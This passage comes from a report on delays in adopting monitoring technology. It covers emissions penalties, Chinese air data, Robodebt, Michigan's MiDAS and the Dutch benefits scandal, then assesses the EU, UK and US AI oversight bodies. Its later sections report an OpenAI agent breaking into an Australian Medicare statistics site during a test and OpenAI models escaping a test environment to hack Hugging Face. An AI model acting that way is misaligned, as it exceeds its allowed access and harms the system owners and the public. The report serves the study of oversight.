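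The penalty for emitting too much is also automatic. In 2004 the owners of four units, out of 3,391 in the programme, paid about $1.4 million for 465 tons that their allowances did not cover, whereas buying the allowances would have cost $139,500. The law fixes the penalty per ton, so EPA generally does not need to go to court. Schakenbach and colleagues credit such rules for the programme's compliance rate of over 99%, but they had no similar programme without automatic penalties to compare it with.

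### China's city air monitors

For years Chinese cities reported their own air pollution, and officials could alter the readings. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, examined daily figures from 2001 to 2010 for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. In about half the cities, they found a suspicious jump between the number of days just above the limit for an official "blue-sky day" and the number just below it.

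From 2012, China automated its air pollution monitors in waves, with different cities switching on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) makes 654 separate comparisons of the pollution reported just before and just after a switch. Changing the monitors would not change the pollution itself that day, so a jump in the figures points to a change in the reporting. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the old figures had shown only about 74% of the true level (100/135).

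People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, so the earlier figures had probably led some of them to protect themselves too little. Ghanem and Zhang's results suggest that manipulation probably explains part of the jump in the figures, although new instruments that read higher could produce a similar jump. Even with automation, an official could still cheat by interfering with the air around a monitor.

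The study measures how automation changed the data, not why China could automate so many cities so quickly. Central command is the obvious explanation, because the national government did not need the agreement of the local officials whose figures it distrusted. But the effect of central command is still a guess, because no comparable country left the choice to its cities at the same time.

### What brought institutions to a decision

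The idea that institutions adopt monitoring technology sooner when they keep the money it brings in fits SESAC but not Italy, which kept the VAT it collected and still waited fourteen years. The Acid Rain Program shows that an institution can act without this incentive, since the penalties go to the US Treasury, not to EPA.

Competition could also explain SESAC's shorter delay, but ASCAP and BMI competed with each other and still took about a decade longer. Most public oversight institutions have no competitors, so better evidence about the effect of competition would be of limited use to them.

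A crisis can prompt a proposal quickly, as the 2010 crash seemed to do for the audit trail, though the SEC had almost certainly begun the work earlier. The crash did not make the system easier to build, and an institution under public pressure may promise too much. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2019, the committee's chairman recalled that the SEC's first design, a real-time system, would have cost an estimated $4 billion to launch and $2.1 billion a year to maintain. The chairman had asked the SEC in 2012 to consider using FINRA's existing system instead, and in 2019 the exchanges hired FINRA to finish the audit trail.

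Imitation may explain why the later Latin American tax authorities had shorter delays, since they could copy a neighbour's working system, but it does not explain why some cities ignored Chicago's free code. It is the only one of these causes that researchers have come close to testing in a randomised experiment.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 mayors attending a convention in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The other 937 received no invitation. The presenter described the letters, showed a template and reported how much the letters had increased tax payments in earlier trials.

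Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32% of municipalities whose mayors were not invited used some form of reminder. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

That figure is larger than the difference between the two groups, because most invited mayors never heard the presentation. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the effect of attending is:

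effect of attending = difference between the groups / difference in attendance

Dividing the difference of about 4 points between the groups by 0.38 gives roughly 10 points. The margin of error is wide, from about zero to 21 points. The estimated effect was about the same in the tax officials' answers as in the mayors', so it is less likely to have come only from mayors telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

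Some mayors in Brazil apparently lacked information, and they had the power to act on it themselves. Officials in the US cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied already had the results of their own trials, so a lack of information could hardly explain why those cities dropped most of the new letters that had worked. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the two findings.

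Hjort and colleagues can't say which part of the session mattered. Some mayors may have learned only that reminder letters exist, and a plain recommendation without the research might have worked as well. In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, Brazilian officials gave about as much weight to studies from the United States as to studies from Colombia and Jamaica, but gave more weight to larger studies. If the same is true of monitoring technology, an institution may not need to see a tool working in a similar country to be persuaded.

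An experiment like this requires many institutions that can each decide alone. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, but the United States has only one stock market audit trail, so researchers can't compare it with a control group. Hjort and colleagues point out that reminder letters are also cheap, simple and not politically sensitive. A mayor who likes the idea can start sending them within weeks, whereas a securities regulator that wants an audit trail still needs a rule, a budget and the cooperation of thousands of firms. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the decision delay for small changes, but not about the build delay.

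Researchers could still test parts of a larger system. For example, they could tell a random half of small tax authorities about a matching tool that others already use, and see which ones commit money to it. The follow-up would have to last much longer than two years, because most of the decision delays in the table lasted that long.

### What got systems built

The Acid Rain Program and Chile are both consistent with a reporting mandate shortening the delay. Chile reached full coverage four years after its mandate, but had not reached it in the previous eleven years, when participation was voluntary. The audit trail is an exception, since the SEC had a binding rule in 2012 but waited twelve years for the finished system.

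One difference was the penalty for lateness. Congress wrote the penalties for missing data into the 1990 law. The SEC attached a financial penalty to its deadlines only in 2020, after proposing that the exchanges publish a plan with "objective milestones" and file it with the SEC. The technology also differed, because power plants could buy monitors that had been on the market since the 1970s, while nobody had built an audit trail on this scale.

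Narrow scope could explain the short delay for both MIDAS, the market data system that the SEC had running within three years, and Chicago's model. The Acid Rain Program was also built quickly, even though it covered over 2,000 units. Each plant could install and test its monitor without waiting for any other plant. In the audit trail, by contrast, one broker's wrong identifier breaks the record of an order that passed through several firms. The number of outside parties therefore seems to matter less than how much they depend on one another.

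A regulator can also start with a narrow scope and widen it later, as Congress did by covering the dirtiest plants first. IISD's *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (2026) recommends introducing monitoring in stages, partly because this gives regulators and firms time to build their skills. This is practitioners' advice, and nobody has measured how many years staging saves.

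Central command doesn't fully explain why some systems were adopted faster than others. It fits China and the Acid Rain Program, where one agency set a single reporting format and gave plants software to check their data. But Brazil's states agreed on a common invoice format, and São Paulo's large taxpayers were using it within four years. The SEC had sole command of EDGAR, its system for company filings, and still took twelve years to make it fully compulsory. It has now proposed to end the joint control of the audit trail by 29 exchanges and associations, by Legis1's count.

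The idea that buying a system shortens the delay fits MIDAS but not the audit trail, whose first contractor lost the job after two years. People who spoke to WatersTechnology blamed the suppliers, the exchanges and the regulators, and traced some of the problems to before the bidding.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

This ranking is by strength of evidence, starting with the strongest.

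| Cause | Best evidence | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, or learning what works elsewhere | A randomised experiment, but only on reminder letters | Decision delay |
| Reporting mandate with penalties | Before-and-after comparisons in several countries, and the Acid Rain Program | Build delay; also the use gap if penalties are automatic |
| Narrow scope, with few firms that depend on one another | Contrasts between projects, some at the same regulator | Build delay |
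| Money that returns to the adopter | Contrasts between a few institutions, with exceptions | Decision delay |
| Crisis | Dates of fiscal crises and tax reforms; one market crash | Decision delay |
| Central command | A few cases that also had mandates | Build delay |
| Competition | One music society | Decision delay |
| Bought system | Two contracts with opposite results | Build delay |

Ranking the causes by the likely size of their effect would change the order. For a large system, a mandate with penalties probably saves far more time than any presentation to officials could, even though the presentation was studied more rigorously. An existing routine made US cities much more likely to keep a tested letter. That evidence is stronger than the evidence for most causes in the table, but it also comes from letters. Financial authorities with dedicated units tend to have deployed more tools,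 but the surveys can't show which came first.

The use gap has the fewest remedies. Most of these causes help only until the system is running, and staff can still ignore what it reports. The Acid Rain Program avoided this problem because each ton emitted without an allowance is itself a violation, so the penalty can be calculated from the number of excess tons. A mismatched invoice or a high-risk restaurant is only a reason for staff to investigate further.

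## When has adopting quickly done harm?

Some institutions have turned a tool's warnings into debts or penalties before anyone had checked them properly. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands demanded money this way from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing or had made an honest mistake.

### Why most alarms can be false

In this invented example, an authority oversees 100,000 cases, and 1% of them break the rules. Its tool catches 90% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

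| | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 1,000 | 900 |
| Follow the rules | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,850 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, or about 15%, are real. The tool is rarely wrong about an honest person, but there are 99 honest people for every rule-breaker. If p is the share of cases that break the rules, s the share of those that the tool catches, and f the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, then:

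share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 20% of cases broke the rules, 82% of the same tool's flags would be correct. For 90% of flags to be correct when only 1% of cases break the rules, the tool could wrongly flag no more than about 0.1% of compliant cases.

If each flag triggers a fine rather than an inspection, 4,950 innocent people have to pay or prove they did nothing wrong. Automatic penalties are risky in welfare because deliberate fraud is rare. Australia's inquiry into its own system heard evidence that welfare fraud there was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

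### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme used tax records of yearly earnings. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to show that the average was wrong, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

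Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits, but the software averages her income over the whole year and counts A$500 as undeclared in each of those fortnights.

Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and when it did, it usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt removed the human investigation, so the department could start as many cases in a week as it usually had in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

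A cabinet committee approved the scheme only 41 days after the minister received the proposal on 12 February 2015. But the department's own analysis in 2014 had already found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Some of the people assessed this way may still have owed something, but averaging almost never produced the right figure.

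The scheme lasted from a pilot in 2015 until late 2019, despite several warnings. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal, and the version that went to cabinet stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and found it consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. Blame avoidance, which can lead officials to reject useful tools, may have helped to keep this harmful scheme running.

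In 2018 the Department of Social Services received outside legal advice that cast doubt on the robodebt scheme but did not pass the advice on, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. Some people won appeals, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government in September 2019 that debts based solely on averaging had no proper legal basis.

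The government refunded or cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts and paid about A$112 million under a first class action settlement. In 2025 it agreed to a second settlement of another A$475 million in compensation, plus costs, which a court approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who ask for an individual assessment should start to receive payments in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the pilot.

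### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated almost the whole process of handling suspected fraud with a system called MiDAS (unrelated to the SEC's market data system, MIDAS). When employers' wage records disagreed with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud, demanded repayment and intercepted tax refunds.

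According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, claimants who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, were found to have committed fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose. The software could not assess intent. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. The agency billed one woman, who had stopped checking her online account, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

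A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software recommended, but the agency let the software decide many cases alone. The firm had also recommended spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over time when better records were missing, which is the error behind Robodebt.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off its automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, and later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

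| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some sources give higher error rates. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 93%, from an early review of only some of the cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92%, because the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That figure may overstate the error rate for all cases, since people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal. The 85% figure is a better estimate, but it does not mean that 85% of these people owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

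Warnings took a long time to have any effect. An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had listened. According to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the director turned off the automatic decisions after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor told her that software was not allowed to decide that someone had committed fraud, and she disputed this.

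Claimants could appeal, but they did so in only about 7% of cases. Many learned of the finding after the 30-day deadline, and the notices did not mention that they could appeal late for a good reason. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two supervisors were immune from a lawsuit by four claimants, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The agency had sent notices to all four, and they could have appealed before it took any money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 other people in January 2024.

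### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found that these staff did not know why a family had received a high score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the scores depended partly on whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

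Staff still made the decisions, but often without establishing what each family had done. An anti-fraud team that suspected a childcare agency could stop payments to all the parents who used it. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit. If the authority decided that they had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it refused them a repayment plan.

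One of the authority's lawyers warned in early 2017 that it had treated parents wrongly, but managers did not act on her advice. That August the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. The courts had upheld the strict repayment rule for years, and the highest administrative court abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the government, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

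### What the cases have in common

Robodebt and MiDAS automated the issuing of debts and penalties as well as the monitoring. The Dutch model, like Chicago's restaurant model, only selected cases for people to examine, so leaving the decision to a person is not enough to prevent this kind of harm. It is unclear how much of the Dutch harm came from the model, because the anti-fraud team and the repayment rule would still have ruined families without it.

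In all three cases, however, people under suspicion had to show that the suspicion was wrong. Under Robodebt, the government could ask people about wages from as far back as 2010, and in Michigan a missed email could count as proof of fraud. In Chicago, by contrast, a restaurant with a high risk score gets a citation only if an inspector finds a violation.

The Acid Rain Program also had automatic penalties and assumed high emissions when a power plant's monitor failed, but it seems to have done no comparable harm. This is probably because its monitors measured emissions directly, while Robodebt estimated fortnightly wages from a yearly total. Power companies also knew the rule in advance and could afford engineers and lawyers. The danger is therefore greatest when a tool infers misconduct from indirect evidence and the people it flags have little ability to challenge it.

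Speed alone does not explain the failures. Michigan signed the contract for MiDAS 26 months before launch, so the system was hardly rushed. Australia had evidence of the averaging error before cabinet approved Robodebt, so a longer wait would have helped only if someone had acted on that evidence. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often fast adoption does harm.

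### Which safeguards cost little time?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations but did not estimate how long any of them would take, so the delays below are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | What it takes | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Compare the tool's flags with staff's own findings before acting on them | Weeks or months |
| Human review before any penalty | Staff who are free to reject a flag | Little, but a permanent cost |
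| Published error rates | Regular checks of a random sample of flags | Almost none |
| A working appeal | Clear notices, and no collection during a dispute | Little |
| Better data | New reports from employers or firms | Often years |
| A new law or audit body | Legislation and a budget | Often years |

Chicago's parallel run took two months. In the invented example, investigating 400 randomly chosen flags would be enough to estimate the share that are real to within about 3.5 percentage points. If reviewing a flag takes an hour, three or four people could review all 5,850 in a year.

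Human review helps only if reviewers look for evidence themselves. Michigan's staff could apply the same rules as the software, which may be why the agency later reversed 44% of the findings that involved an investigator. Appeals are no substitute for review. If only 7% of the 4,950 innocent people in the example appealed, and all of them won, about 4,600 would still face a penalty.

Better data would have prevented the averaging errors. But Michigan often had trouble getting weekly wage figures from employers, and requiring employers to provide them would add to reporting costs that already burden small firms most. Legal reform is slow too. By 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, Australia had largely completed the recommended changes to its system of review and accountability, but Carney argues that a future government could still keep the workings of a similar scheme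 secret.

### The harm from looking too late

Adopting monitoring technology slowly also hurts people, though less visibly. Songwriters may never learn that plays of their songs went uncounted, and residents of a city may never learn that officials altered its pollution readings.

Weak checks on benefits are expensive as well. The agency that ran MiDAS made at least $3.9 billion in improper payments, mostly during the pandemic, and will probably never recover most of the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. This does not show that faster monitoring would have stopped the losses. A poorly targeted tool can also miss the worst offenders. The legal scholar Gilman argues that fraud by organised criminals has grown while governments' automated responses have fallen disproportionately on vulnerable people.

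An authority can use a monitoring tool without automatic penalties by having people review the cases it flags. In the invented example, 900 rule-breakers escape without the tool, while automatic penalties catch them but also punish 4,950 innocent people. If reviewers cleared 95% of the innocent people and mistakenly cleared 10% of the rule-breakers, the authority would catch 810 rule-breakers and wrongly punish about 250 people. It could start flagging cases as soon as the tool works, and hold back the penalties until it has tested both the tool and the reviewers.

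## How far behind model deployment are AI oversight bodies?

Public bodies that oversee AI often have to ask a company for its model before they can test a new tool, whereas a tax authority already holds the tax records. In late 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing new models before their release, but only because the companies let it. The EU AI Office had gained a legal right to demand access in August, but had so far reported using its new powers only to ask for information. The US government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its results.

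The governments that created these bodies have already decided to oversee AI models in some form. In the EU, that decision is binding law, so the decision delay is over, but the build delay continues.

### What there is to monitor

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator could give a model 100 attempts to break into a protected machine on a practice computer network and count how often it succeeds. An oversight body can also require documents from the developer, such as its own assessment of the model's risks or reports of serious incidents. Or it can ask for the developer's records, including internal test results and logs of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have done.

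An evaluation shows how a model behaved during the test, while logs record what it does once people are using it.

| Kind of monitoring | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Routine at AISI before release, with companies' consent |
| Required documents | A legal duty in the EU since August 2025; formal requests since August 2026 |
| Incident reports | A legal duty in the EU for the most advanced models, but in November the Commission still had to ask two companies how many incidents there had been |
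| Developers' records | The EU AI Office can request them, but no public body is known to receive them continuously |

AISI runs its own tests, though it needs the company's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* therefore goes too far when it argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the company itself or a vendor it chose. An open letter to EU leaders is easier to defend because its complaint is narrower. Its signatories objected that the EU's most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used.

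### The EU's timetable

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act gave developers a year to comply before the Commission could enforce these rules. The dates below come from the law firm WSGR and from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

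| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

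The last two dates are postponements. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due in August 2026, sixteen months before the new date. National authorities will enforce much of this part of the Act, and many governments were late in preparing for it. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, citing a European Parliament briefing).

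All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, assess and reduce risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's enforcement powers, which form a sequence. The office can first demand documents and information (Article 91). If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The maximum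 fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

None of these powers makes a company wait for approval before it releases a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with companies before using these powers, and that the dialogues will continue and perhaps intensify.

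The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The questions covered copyright, transparency and the safety of the most advanced models.

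Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, pointed out that the Commission could even recall a model. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had happened, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggested. The open letter to EU leaders urged the Commission to go further and use its powers to evaluate and remove models and to fine companies, which suggests that the Commission had not publicly done any of these.

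Four months without a fine is not unusual, though. The Commission's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which imposed new duties on large online platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first case, against X, within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team on those cases also had more staff and years of experience in competition law.

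### How many people supervise models in Brussels?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to about 165 because they count different people.

| Who is in the count | Staff |
|---|---|
| The unit that evaluates the most advanced models | 36 |
| That unit and the unit for regulation and compliance | 71 |
| The whole AI Office, including 40 new posts | About 165 |

The first figure is from The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The second is from Politis, which reports that about 40 more posts should become available in the two units during 2027. The third is the least well supported, because Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, cites no document for it. If it is right, the AI Office had about 125 people before the new posts, and fewer than a third of them evaluated the most advanced models.

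The non-profit Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 71 people in the AI Office's two units are a fairer comparison than the office's total of 165, though not all of the 71 supervise models.

Staff can also do little without access to the model. In the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. A company that refuses access now risks a fine, but there is no public case yet of the AI Office using this power.

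### Testing by consent in Britain

AISI opened in November 2023 and is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US centre's $10 million budget is reportedly about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI has roughly $80 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled technical staff despite paying less than private companies.

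They want AISI to take on a larger role, so they have reason to praise it, but they also acknowledge its main weakness, which is that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. It may have missed little in that time, but a request from a foreign government had been enough to interrupt British testing.

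### The US centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a division of the Commerce Department, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

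Two former officials said the centre's staff had since been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that political pressure or deference to the industry could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre is not publishing its reports, so outsiders have little chance of finding out who is right.

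The centre is still doing some work. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports, but a committee vote is an early step.

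### Comparing the clocks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time. It defines length by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a delay of m months, it would therefore grow by a factor of:

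growth = 2^(m / 3.6)

For one year this gives 2^3.33, or about 10, and for two years about 100.

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's loss of access | 17 days | 1.1 times |
| Chicago's trial of its restaurant model | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| From the EU's duties to its powers to enforce them | 12 months | 10 times |
| Postponement of the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 22 times |
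| BMI's test of song recognition data | Almost 2 years | Almost 100 times |

The danger a model poses depends on what it has access to, who is using it and how good its safeguards are, as well as on the length of the tasks it can do. A model that can do a 20-hour task is therefore not necessarily ten times as dangerous as one that can do a 2-hour task. The trend may also change. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, task length would rise only fourfold during a one-year delay.

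The calculation does show how quickly a test can become too easy. Suppose an oversight body writes software tests when the best models can manage tasks that take a person 25 hours, and its hardest test would take a person 100 hours. At METR's rate, the best models will pass tests of that length half the time after two doublings, or about seven months. Before long, most new models will pass nearly everything, and the body will no longer be able to tell from the tests which of them is more capable. The invented fisheries authority didn't have this problem, because its trackers still recorded a boat's position however much the boat improved.

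The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Nobody can reliably recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the gap holds, an oversight body that finds a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model has perhaps four to seven months to warn hospitals and power companies before anyone can download a similar model.

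AISI itself has warned that AI could improve faster than people's means of supervising it unless something changes. The warning came in a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI has tested many of these models, so its opinion deserves weight, but it is making a forecast and has not measured the gap.

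### Three months to learn of a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent on a test run broke into the Medical Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The test run involved research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said that the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached anyone's personal details, according to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026).

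Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach in September. The three months before that may include both time when OpenAI had not noticed the breach and time when it knew but had not told the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found emails and texts showing that the government was also responsible for some of the delay in responding.

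US regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 stock market crash, but they knew within minutes that something had happened. In the Medicare case, the government did not know there was anything to investigate. Testing before release might not have helped, because the agent did the damage during a test. A legal duty to report such breaches would not have helped until OpenAI noticed the breach. Australia is considering such a duty in laws that would start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

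The EU had a similar experience in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". By then, an EU duty to report serious incidents had applied to new models for almost a year, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

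### Where AI oversight has moved faster

Britain opened AISI one year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied less than three years after the launch, and the Commission could enforce them less than four years after it. By comparison, Italy began requiring electronic invoices for private sales fourteen years after Chile's first electronic invoices. The EU had a head start because drafting of the AI Act began before ChatGPT existed. The comparison also favors the AI bodies because it stops when their powers begin. Even after adopting its binding rule, the SEC waited twelve years for a finished audit trail.

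The AI Office has some advantages that the SEC lacked. It can fine a company directly, whereas the SEC attached a financial penalty to its deadlines only ten years after proposing the audit trail. Its first requests went to a little over 30 companies, while the audit trail needed data from thousands of brokers. It can also question one company without waiting for all of them to agree on a joint plan.

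Testing tools have also spread quickly. AISI gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes already use it, including the American one. Inspect is probably easier for other institutions to adopt than Chicago's free restaurant-inspection software was, because evaluators in different countries test many of the same models.

Governments have also reacted quickly to incidents. Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator on 10 November, about two months after it learned of the Medicare breach, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The regulator will still need a law, a budget and staff before it can monitor anything.

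Unlike any of the older systems, AISI's tests can find a problem before the public has the model. A collecting society counts a song after a station has played it, and the audit trail gives regulators linked data six days after a trade. But once companies release models as agents, governments still depend largely on those companies to tell them what the agents have done.

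## Which of these conditions could AI oversight bodies create?

AI oversight bodies could, on their own authority, share their tests, begin with a narrow task and copy what works elsewhere. Only a legislature can require developers to report to them, let them charge fees and give them a legal right to examine a model. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, and laws that several US states have passed since 2025 provide some of these, but the reports that AI developers have to send are still much less useful for oversight than electronic invoices.

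### Reports in a set form

A firm in Chile has to issue an electronic invoice for every sale, but an AI developer has to file an incident report only when something has gone wrong, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether it has.

In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's safety duties, including the duty to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have different deadlines. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* and Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act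 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

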